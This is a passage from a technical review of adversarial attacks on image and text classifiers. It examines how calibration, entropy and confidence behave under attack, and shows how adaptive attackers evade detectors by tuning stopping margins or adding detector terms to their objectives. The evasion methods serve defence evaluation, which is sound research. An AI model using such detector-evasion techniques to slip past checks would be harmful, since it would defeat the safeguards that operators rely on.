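A single calibration score can hide differences between images that are easy to attack and images that are hard to attack. Temperature scaling applies the same constant to every image, so it cannot correct the easily attacked images more than the others. Qin and colleagues instead trained networks with softer labels, which set the target probability of the correct class below one, for images that were easier to attack. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 6.1% for an ordinary network, 4.3% after temperature scaling and 2.3% with the softer labels. On CIFAR-10, the errors were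 2.5%, 0.8% and 0.6%. All these figures are for unattacked images, so they do not establish how an attack would change the entropy of networks trained with softer labels.

### Temperature scaling can reverse the direction

With two classes, as the previous section showed, temperature scaling never changes the direction of the entropy change. With three classes, it can. At temperature T, the covariance formula becomes

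ΔH ≈ −Cov(z, dz) / T²,

where the covariance uses the rescaled probabilities. Take the logits z = (2, 1, 0) and a small perturbation dz proportional to (0, 1, −3), which raises the second logit and lowers the third by three times as much. At T = 1, the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the covariance is +0.285, so the entropy falls. At T = 0.25, they are (0.982, 0.018, 0.0003) and the covariance is −0.016, so the entropy rises. Exact calculations agree: for dz = (0, 0.1, −0.3), the entropy falls by 0.027 nats at T = 1 and rises by 0.031 nats at T = 0.25.

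The reversal occurs because the perturbation narrows the gap between the first and second logits while widening both gaps to the third. At T = 1, the third class has enough probability that the widening gaps lower entropy overall. At T = 0.25, it has almost none, so entropy depends almost entirely on the gap between the first two classes and rises as that gap narrows.

The same numbers also describe the calibration of an overconfident network. Suppose the network's raw logits are (8, 4, 0) and calibration on held-out data gives a temperature of 4. Before scaling, a small perturbation in the direction (0, 1, −3) raises the entropy. After scaling, the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the same perturbation lowers the entropy. The effect changes sign at a temperature of about 2.1. Calibration can therefore cause an entropy detector to rank a perturbed input as less suspicious than the clean input, when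 it would have ranked it as more suspicious before calibration.

Changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence or entropy. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which image A has the probabilities (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) and image B has (0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20). A initially has the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.3 its confidence is 0.59 and B's is 0.77. The entropy ranking also reverses, at a somewhat lower temperature. A's entropy is initially 1.11 nats and B's is 1.33, but at a temperature of 0.2 they are 0.65 and 0.39.

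In practice, such reordering seems to have a small effect on clean data. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They compared the accuracy of the accepted predictions with that of an ideal ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap from the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. An entropy detector also depends on ranking, so a lower calibration error alone is weak evidence that the detector will separate attacked inputs from clean ones.

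### Clean calibration does not constrain perturbed outputs

A perfectly calibrated classifier can have an entropy that no attack can change. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to the first of two classes, and the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for every input. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time. Since its output is constant, its entropy stays at 0.325 nats under any perturbation.

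A classifier can be calibrated and still be extremely sensitive to perturbations. Two classifiers that give identical outputs on every clean input have identical calibration errors, but their outputs a short distance away can differ completely. After the same perturbation, one might give (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0.01, 0.99). Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove a related result for single points. However large the margin and however small the loss required at a point, some classifier meets both requirements and still has logits that change arbitrarily fast nearby. The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, and trained networks may be much smoother.

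A bound on calibration under attack therefore needs information about the gradient. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence bin by a sum of three terms:

clean calibration error + sampling error + L · R

R is the L2 perturbation budget, and L is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among the inputs in the bin. If the clean error is 0.02, the sampling error is 0.06, L is 3 and R is 0.1, the bound is 0.02 + 0.06 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The gradient term contributes 0.30 of this, so perfect clean calibration would reduce the bound only to 0.36.

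Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets with a budget of 0.1. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the calibration images, the measured error stayed below the bound in 90 to 99% of bins for vision transformers. The bound was often loose, differing from the measured error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50 for the two smaller models. It can also fail, because it uses the gradient at the clean input in place of the steepest slope within the budget, and because its sampling term does not cover accuracy lost to an attack. Even a valid bound of this kind would limit only how much confidence changes, not whether it rises or falls.

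### Attacks that damage calibration but keep the label

An attacker can ruin calibration without changing any predicted class. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with four versions of PGD that raise or lower the probability of either the true class or the predicted class. Each version stops when a step changes the predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) imposes the same constraint. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect the attack.

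The table gives the results for ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The measure is a variant of expected calibration error that puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

| Attack | Calibration error, standard training | Calibration error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Raise the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% |
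| Lower the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% |

The most damaging attack on the standard network lowers the probability of the true class while holding the label fixed, as in the two-class calculation, so correct predictions lose confidence and wrong ones generally gain it. Raising the predicted class's probability caused a calibration error of about 24%, and lowering it caused about 25%, although these attacks would normally move the entropy in opposite directions. The size of the calibration error under attack therefore doesn't show whether entropy has risen or fallen.

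Good calibration under attack does not require higher entropy. When perturbations raised the adversarially trained network's confidence, its calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because it was underconfident on clean images. This higher confidence would normally mean lower entropy.

Emde and colleagues also calculated how bad calibration could become under any attack within a given size limit. They used Gaussian smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. Smoothing gives a radius within which the predicted class cannot change, unless the estimate is wrong, which has a small probability. It also gives lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the confidence within that radius.

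Their first target was the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The highest possible score comes from giving every correct prediction its lowest allowed confidence and every wrong prediction its highest:

worst Brier score = (1/N) [ Σ_correct (1 − l)² + Σ_wrong u² ]

Suppose ten predictions each have a confidence of 0.9, nine are correct, and an attack can move each confidence only within the range 0.80 to 0.95. The clean Brier score is 0.09, and the worst case is 0.126. The expected calibration error changes much more, from zero to 0.275, if the nine correct predictions move to 0.80, the wrong one moves to 0.95, and these values fall in separate bins. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about twice the clean score for lightly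 smoothed models and less than 50% above it for more heavily smoothed models.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin and a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. Emde and colleagues treated the assignment of predictions to bins as part of the optimisation and solved the problem numerically. The solver can fail to find the true maximum, so its results are estimates of the worst case.

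These estimates were high for smoothed, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models: 10.9% at a radius of 0.05, 27.8% at 0.20 and 49.3% at 0.50. Further training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration lowered the estimate at 0.50 to 41.3%, but improved results on ImageNet by only 1 to 2%. Confidence can therefore remain a poor guide to accuracy under attack even when the predicted class is guaranteed not to change.

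### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

Poor calibration can also distort tests of an attack's effect. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied this in text classifiers, where an attack replaces words or alters characters, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Many such attacks try a change, check how it affects the class probabilities and keep it if it helps. If the classifier gives nearly every input a confidence of almost one, the probabilities barely move, so the attack gets little information about which changes help.

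In one experiment, dividing a film-review classifier's logits by a very small temperature made it extremely overconfident but left every predicted class unchanged, so it had exactly the same weaknesses as before. Its accuracy nevertheless rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under the TextFooler attack, and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, which alters characters. The attacker then fitted a new temperature on clean labelled data, used the rescaled outputs to search for adversarial texts, and submitted those texts to the original classifier. Accuracy fell back to 17.8% under TextFooler and 21.6% under DeepWordBug.

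The same illusion of robustness can arise by accident. One adversarial training method normalised its gradients, which pushed average confidence on clean reviews to 99.97%. The resulting classifier's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, but it fell to 18.4% after the attacker recalibrated the classifier. Extreme underconfidence also misled some attacks. Fitting a temperature on clean data did little to expose this, so the attacker had to choose the temperature that made the attack most successful.

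The ordinary classifier's average confidence fell from 97.1% on clean reviews to 86.0% on attacked ones, while the overconfident version's fell only from 99.98% to 99.95%. With two classes, rescaling the logits cannot change how a fixed set of inputs ranks by entropy. But an entropy detector with a threshold set for the ordinary classifier would flag almost none of the overconfident version's attacked reviews.

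Raina and colleagues did find a real benefit from training at a high temperature. Dividing the logits by 200 during training forces the network to spread them further apart, which makes the predicted class harder to change. Even after the attacker recalibrated the outputs, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1 to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports much greater robustness to gradient-based attacks for image classifiers trained at high temperatures. Widely spread logits also make the network extremely confident when it runs at a temperature of 1, so part of such a gain could be illusory unless the attacker recalibrates the outputs first.

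## The 2016 softmax detector and attacks that stop at the decision boundary

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed one of the first ways to detect attacks from a classifier's output probabilities. They had already found that classifiers tend to give out-of-distribution inputs a lower maximum probability, and they applied the same idea to adversarial images. Their softmax detector works against attacks that stop soon after the predicted class changes, because the top two classes then have nearly equal probabilities, but it fails against attacks that continue until the wrong class is much more probable than any other.

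### An entropy detector under another name

The detector's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the softmax output p with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K:

KL(p ‖ u) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / (1/K)) = log K − H

Since log K is constant, a low divergence means a high entropy, and the two scores rank inputs identically. With ten classes, an even split between two of them has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a divergence of log 10 − log 2 = 1.609 nats. Hendrycks and Gimpel also considered the maximum softmax probability as a score.

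Their attacks pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. One was a single FGSM step, and the other took many steps of 1/255 with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. They kept an adversarial image only if the target class had a probability above 50%. They argued that an attack that stops at around 50% is often easy to detect because clean images tend to have a higher top probability.

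A low top probability also means a high entropy, because the average surprisal cannot be lower than the surprisal of the most probable class:

H ≥ −log p_max.

At the decision boundary, the top two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. The entropy there is therefore at least log 2, or 0.693 nats, however many classes there are. A ten-class prediction with a confidence of 0.99 has an entropy of at most 0.078 nats, so an attack that stops at the boundary must raise it by a factor of at least 8.8. The bound does not guarantee a rise if the original prediction already has an entropy of log 2 or more.

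Hendrycks and Gimpel give no AUROC for the softmax detector. Their best-known figures, from 0.924 to 1.0, are for another detector in the same paper, which uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for unusual pixel patterns. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) tested a plain confidence threshold against the standard Carlini–Wagner attack on a ResNet-32 network and found an AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on MNIST.

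*Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports similar evidence from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 92% on clean images and 43% or less on images attacked with JSMA. These averages show that the attack raised average entropy. With ten classes, an average confidence of 92% allows an average entropy of at most 0.45 nats, while an average of 43% or less requires at least 0.84 nats.

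### What happens when the attack continues

Pang and colleagues repeated the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks and changed only the stopping point. They set κ = 10, so that the target logit had to lead every other logit by at least 10. With ten classes, this lead puts the top probability above 0.999 and the entropy below 0.005 nats. The AUROC of the confidence threshold fell from 0.995 to 0.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.986 to 0.0 on MNIST, because almost every attacked image had higher confidence than almost every clean one.

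A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would catch nearly all of these images, but the attacker can choose a κ between the two extremes. In the two-class case, a κ of 2.44 gives a confidence of 0.92, the average that *Feature Squeezing* reports for clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could also draw a new κ for each image from the margins of clean predictions. The attacked images would then have the same distribution of two-class entropies as the clean ones, and no entropy threshold or pair of thresholds could do better than chance.

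Pang and colleagues tried to make near-ties even easier to detect by training networks to give all the wrong classes equal probabilities. If an attack keeps those probabilities equal, the top class can't tie with one of them without tying with all of them, and a ten-class output then has its maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Confidence still failed as a detector on these networks when κ was 10, with an AUROC of 0.002 on CIFAR-10. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of the training images reached 0.918 in the same test.

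By 2017 some researchers were already avoiding near-ties when they tested defences. *Feature Squeezing* tuned its attacks to produce high confidence because a defender could otherwise reject the images easily. After tuning, DeepFool images averaged 73% confidence on CIFAR-10, still below the clean average, and 80% on ImageNet, where clean images averaged 75%. Even an attack designed to find the nearest boundary can therefore produce images with ordinary confidence if the attacker extends the perturbation a little.

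High entropy in these experiments thus indicates where the attack stopped. An input does not have high entropy simply because it is adversarial, and an attacker who knows about the detector can remove the high entropy.

### The cost of matching clean images

Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that an attacker could manipulate the softmax score, and tested what the attacker would have to give up to do so. They measured the mean and standard deviation of the KL divergence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They then required the attack to keep its divergence within a set distance of that mean by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the divergence approaches either bound. They gave the attack 1,000 steps to succeed.

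| Allowed distance from the clean mean | L2 change | L∞ change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| ½ standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| ¼ standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Matching the clean profile made the attack fail on 17 to 37% of images and the successful perturbations larger. Under the tightest limit, the largest change to any colour value rose from about 21 to 39 on a scale of 0 to 255. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that image quality must decline for the softmax output to look typical.

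The L2 column probably exaggerates how much larger the constrained perturbations were than the unconstrained ones. If the entries are averages, an L2 distance of 2.82 is impossible given the reported L∞ change of 0.153 and L1 change of 44.2. The column may hold squared distances, in which case the constrained perturbations were 1.6 to 2.6 times as large, rather than 2.5 to 6.6 times.

A better attack may also need much less extra perturbation to produce confident errors. In *Feature Squeezing*, the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, with an average confidence of 97 to 98% and an L∞ change of only 0.034 to 0.042. That is about half the change Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack needed even with no constraint on its softmax output. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but confident errors did not require conspicuous perturbations.

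How Hendrycks and Gimpel imposed the constraint may explain some of the difficulty. An image cannot move smoothly from one class to another without passing through a tie, where the predictive entropy is at least 0.693 nats. If the penalty keeps the entropy near the clean average throughout the search, and that average is well below 0.693, the attack has to jump over the boundary in a single step. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no such restriction and can pass through high-entropy outputs, since the detector is applied only to the final image.

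### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters and can include the detector in the attack's objective.

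In the table, "distortion" means the average L2 size of the perturbation.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, or a separate classifier (two detectors) | Caught about 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false positives | Evaded every time on MNIST, with about 10% more distortion |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% with 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Evaded with 34% more distortion |
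| PCA of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier using only the main PCA components | Not tested separately | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of the inner layers | Caught 62% with 37% false positives on MNIST | Already ineffective |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Failed on both datasets | Already ineffective |
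| Density of similar training images | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST; distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, with about five times the distortion on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Corrected about 80% of near-boundary errors | Evaded with no extra distortion |

Carlini and Wagner attacked the extra-class detector without using its parameters. They trained their own copy on half of the data and made adversarial images against that copy. These images fooled the defended model 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed against an undefended model.

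Carlini and Wagner did not include the softmax detector among the ten they tested, although they remark in passing that an adversary can easily control a network's reported confidence. Their evidence against it is indirect and comes from the PCA detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to attack the PCA detector with the same kind of penalty they used for the softmax score. Their attack failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which made the PCA detector look hard to evade.

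Carlini and Wagner found that the detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digits are almost always zero and ordinary attacks change them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector could not distinguish clean images from attacked ones there. On MNIST, an attack that left the later PCA components unchanged went undetected. Earlier attempts to evade the detector had failed because the search was weak. A weak search may also explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel needed larger perturbations to evade the softmax detector.

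*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. *AEGIS* makes the same point about early detectors based on softmax probabilities and entropy, which assumed that attacks lower confidence.

### Very large logits can hide behind ordinary probabilities

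Some researchers use softmax confidence to judge how strong an adversarial example is, calling confident errors strong and near-ties weak. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, showed that confident errors can be weak and near-ties can be strong.

Very different logits can produce the same confidence. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the difference between the logits exceeds about 17, so increasing the difference further doesn't change the output. Ozbulak and colleagues altered a photograph of an arctic fox so that a ResNet-50 network classified it as a radio. They continued the attack to produce three versions with top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, all with a confidence of 1. The highest logit for any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

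A defender can easily spot logits that large by checking them before the softmax. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) set a separate upper limit on the winning logit for each class, high enough that no genuine image in their datasets exceeded it. The limits excluded 26% of the range up to the highest logit their attacks could reach on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75 to 89% on ImageNet.

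These percentages are not detection rates, because most attacks don't need to go near the top of the range. A lead of 10 is enough for a confident error, and genuine ImageNet images can have logits several times larger than that. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the limits can keep the logits below them, and they recommend the method only as a first check that takes little computation.

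Conversely, an attacker can make a heavily optimised attack produce a high-entropy prediction, as if the classifier were uncertain. The attacker raises the logits of two wrong classes together, raising the lower one more at each step to keep them close. Suppose their logits are 20.4 and 20 while all the others are near zero. The probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Logits of 200.4 and 200 give the same probabilities and entropy, even though the attack has pushed both classes ten times as far.

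Ozbulak and colleagues tested this by attacking about 2,000 images on VGG-16 and then showing them to ResNet-50. As the attack continued, more of the images also fooled ResNet-50, yet VGG-16's average confidence stayed near 0.6. The experiment did not limit how visible the perturbations were and left out images that never fooled ResNet-50, so it does not establish how often such attacks succeed within a small perturbation budget. It does show that an attack can grow stronger without lowering the entropy of the attacked network's predictions. A high-entropy detector would flag these images, but only because the attacker chose to keep the probabilities of the two classes close together.

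## CIFAR classifiers under attacks that use their full budget

An attack that uses its full budget usually pushes an image far past the decision boundary. By the two-class rule, entropy ends lower than it started if the margin falls by more than twice its clean value. Most experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, fit this prediction. The main exceptions are attacks that do not get far past the boundary.

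### Entropy falls as attacks get stronger

Ma and colleagues measured predictive entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under seven attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, an iterative attack with momentum, an attack that shifts pixels instead of recolouring them, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They plotted the entropy of the attacked images against the classification loss, which they treat as the measure of an attack's strength. Most attacks produced low entropy, and loss and entropy were negatively correlated on all three datasets. Weak attacks such as DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, left entropy higher.

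With two classes, this correlation follows from arithmetic. A prediction is wrong once the loss exceeds log 2 (0.693), after which entropy can only fall as the loss grows. It is 0.66 nats at a loss of 1, 0.20 at a loss of 3 and 0.02 at a loss of 6. With ten classes, a loss of 6 fixes the correct class's probability at 0.0025, but the entropy can be anywhere from 0.02 nats, if one wrong class has all the remaining probability, to 2.21 nats, if the nine wrong classes share it equally. The measured correlation therefore suggests that strong attacks tend to concentrate probability on one wrong class. This is likely because the loss gradient raises each wrong logit in proportion to its class's probability, so the leading wrong class gains the most.

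Ma and colleagues also found a high error rate at low entropy for PGD images. This does not imply that attacked images have lower entropy than clean ones, because the classifier may have been even more confident on the clean images. Judging a detector requires comparing the two sets of images directly.

Adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker places over part of an image, were an exception. In this test they covered half of the image, and they caused few low-entropy errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues attribute this to each patch having to work on many images, whereas PGD tailors each perturbation to a single image.

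### A defence that raises entropy and then lowers it

Ma and colleagues used the low-entropy pattern to build a defence called REAL, which alters suspicious images before the classifier makes its final prediction. REAL extends an earlier method, SOAP, which trains the network on an auxiliary task alongside classification, such as giving the same answer for an image and a rotated copy. Attacked images tend to have a high loss on this task, so SOAP adjusts their pixels to reduce that loss.

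REAL adds entropy to this adjustment in two stages. The first stage lowers the auxiliary loss while raising entropy, which moves a confident error back towards the decision boundary. The second stage lowers both, so that the image ends with a confident prediction. The weight on entropy depends on V, the current entropy divided by its maximum:

weight when raising entropy = α(1 − V)²

weight when lowering entropy = αV²

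The experiments use α = 0.25, which gives an image with V = 0.1 a weight of 0.20 in the first stage. If V is 0.9 when the second stage begins, the weight in that stage is also 0.20.

Entropy falls on both sides of the boundary, so lowering it cannot by itself lead the image back to the correct class. The auxiliary loss has to provide the direction. Tests of REAL's parts on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Under PGD, a ResNet-18 was 24% accurate with the entropy stages alone, 51% with the auxiliary loss alone and 54% with both. Repeating the two stages for up to five rounds raised accuracy to 61%, and adding the variable weights raised it to 62%. Most of REAL's improvement over SOAP therefore came from the repetition.

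The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The attacks did not take the defence into account.

| Images | No defence | SOAP | SOAP with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.5% | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| FGSM | 15.4% | 51.0% | 58.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 74.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepFool | 6.3% | 74.8% | 82.0% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

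The defended network did better on Carlini–Wagner images than on clean ones. This may be because one of REAL's stopping rules accepts an altered image once the auxiliary loss is low and the predicted label has changed. Changing the label can correct a wrong prediction, such as one caused by a successful attack, but it makes a right prediction wrong. On CIFAR-100, REAL raised accuracy under PGD from 27.6% to 35.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 52.9% to 44.3%.

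REAL first checks whether an image needs altering, and leaves it alone if both its entropy and its auxiliary loss are below thresholds based on the averages for clean images. The check therefore treats low entropy as a sign of a clean image, although the defence is based on the observation that attacked images have low entropy. If an image is misclassified with low entropy, only its auxiliary loss can make it fail the check. The check was 83 to 88% accurate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images overlapped with clean ones on both measures, and most of them passed the check.

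Ma and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One maximised the classification loss minus the auxiliary loss, plus the entropy multiplied by a constant σ. Increasing σ made the attack more effective at first and then less effective. This may be because, as in the two-class calculation, entropy and loss rise together until the image reaches the boundary, but beyond it a large σ stops the image from moving much further. In that calculation, without the auxiliary term, the attack continues indefinitely if σ is below about 3.6. At σ = 5, it settles where the wrong class has a probability of 0.63 and the entropy is 0.66 nats. The image is still misclassified, but it is so close to the boundary that a small correction can reverse the prediction.

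The other attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence, removes most of the protection in the table. It targets the classifier and the image adjustment together using BPDA, which estimates gradients through steps that have no usable gradient of their own. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 18.7% with REAL, compared with 3.6% for SOAP alone and 4.0% for no defence. For a larger network, the figures were 20.5%, 11.3% and 17.2%, so REAL added only about three percentage points to the undefended accuracy.

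### Detectors that do worse than chance

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh directly compared clean and attacked images on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. They tested each network with three different random seeds, for a total of 42 runs. In each run, they attacked 500 test images with ten steps of PGD, using no information about any detector.

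The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones at three L∞ budgets. The last two columns give it for separating clean images from two out-of-distribution sets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.853 | 0.890 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.853 | 0.889 |
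| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.889 |
| Consistency, six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.844 | 0.841 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.846 | 0.910 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.811 | 0.768 |

A confidence detector treats low confidence as a sign of an attack. At a budget of 8/255, an attacked image had lower confidence than a clean one in only 2.3% of random pairs, so the detector ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The trend across budgets matches the two-class rule, because with a larger budget, the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class than it originally was in the correct class on more images.

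Energy scores are computed from the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. They keep information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards, but this did not help distinguish attacked images from clean ones. PGD probably raised the wrong class's logit enough to make attacked images look like confident clean ones on this measure too.

The table reports results for confidence but not for entropy. With two classes, the two measures always rank images the same way, but with ten they can disagree when the confidences are close. An image with a confidence of 0.92 has an entropy of 0.45 nats if the other nine classes share the rest equally, while an image with a confidence of 0.90 has only 0.33 nats if one other class has all the rest. Larger differences in confidence prevent such disagreements. An attacked image with a confidence of 0.999 has an entropy of at most 0.010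 nats, and a clean one with a confidence of 0.95 has at least 0.199. An entropy detector would therefore very probably fail at 8/255 as well, but its AUROC at 2/255 could differ somewhat from 0.370.

Confidence and entropy performed almost equally in a different task, finding misclassified clean images. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876 and entropy had 0.870.

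### Why reversing the threshold is not a general repair

Flagging high confidence instead of low would change the three PGD AUROCs to 0.630, 0.895 and 0.977, with the highest at the largest budget. But the reversed detector would fail on inputs that the original detector handled well. Its AUROC would be 0.110 on SVHN and 0.147 on CIFAR-100, because the networks were usually less confident about unfamiliar images than about clean ones. It would also miss minimal attacks, which leave the top two classes nearly tied.

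The two-class rule predicts that a very small attack on correctly classified images lowers their confidence, which would put the original detector's AUROC slightly above 0.5. At a budget of 2/255, the AUROC had already fallen to 0.370. If the rule holds for these networks, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 at some budget between zero and 2/255, and neither direction of the threshold works there. A defender who does not know the attacker's budget therefore cannot know which direction to choose.

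### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

Kalita and Singh designed their consistency score to measure how stable a classifier's prediction is under mild changes to the image, as distinct from how confident it is. They make six changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two quantities: the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and one minus the average change in confidence.

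The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as predicted before the experiment. But its AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.726 as the budget grew, probably because a stronger attack puts the image so deep inside the wrong class that a mild change can't bring it back. The noise-only version fell furthest, to 0.061, which means attacked images were more stable under faint noise than clean ones.

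*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports similar results. It measures how a classifier's confidence varies as a mask slides across the image, and calls this an entropy, although it differs from predictive entropy. For four of nine attacks, including PGD, the distribution of this measure closely resembled that for clean images.

Two scores based on the network's internal features held up better at large budgets. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, improved from 0.723 to 0.875. The other score, which measures how far the features move under the six changes, was the best detector at every budget. Like the consistency score, it needs seven passes through the network per image instead of one.

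The consistency score failed against an attacker who knew about it. The adaptive attack maximised

classification loss − λ × instability under the six changes.

Kalita and Singh ran it with 20 steps on four of the networks.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
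| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

The results at λ = 1 are more concerning than the lowest AUROCs, which came at λ = 5. At λ = 5, more than 90% of the attacks left the prediction unchanged, so the detector mostly missed images that had become more stable without becoming wrong. At λ = 1 and 8/255, the attack still changed 86% of predictions, while the detector's AUROC was only 0.67.

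Kalita and Singh conclude that under this objective an attacker can rarely both fool the network and keep the prediction stable. They tested only three values of λ and one form of attack, and they note that stronger attacks may overcome the trade-off. Earlier detectors, such as the PCA detector from 2016, also seemed hard to evade until someone searched for attacks more effectively.

### The same attack on networks trained differently

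An attack with a large budget can still leave entropy high if it uses that budget poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou and colleagues trained two networks with the same six-layer design on CIFAR-10. One learned by standard supervised training, which minimises the classification loss. The other learned by reinforcement, picking a class for each image and receiving a reward if the class was correct. It made half of its choices at random to encourage exploration.

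Zou and colleagues attacked both networks and found that the reinforcement-trained one had higher average entropy at every perturbation size. They illustrate the difference with an output of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) for the supervised network and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for the reinforcement-trained one. The first has an entropy of 0.11 nats, and the second has 1.09 nats, which is almost the maximum for three classes.

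They attribute this to PGD making less progress against the reinforcement-trained network. Successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions on the supervised network (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but in slightly opposed directions on the reinforcement-trained one (about −0.2), where they were also about six times smaller. In terms of the two-class rule, an attack that keeps changing direction lowers the margin less, so more images stay near the boundary, where entropy is high.

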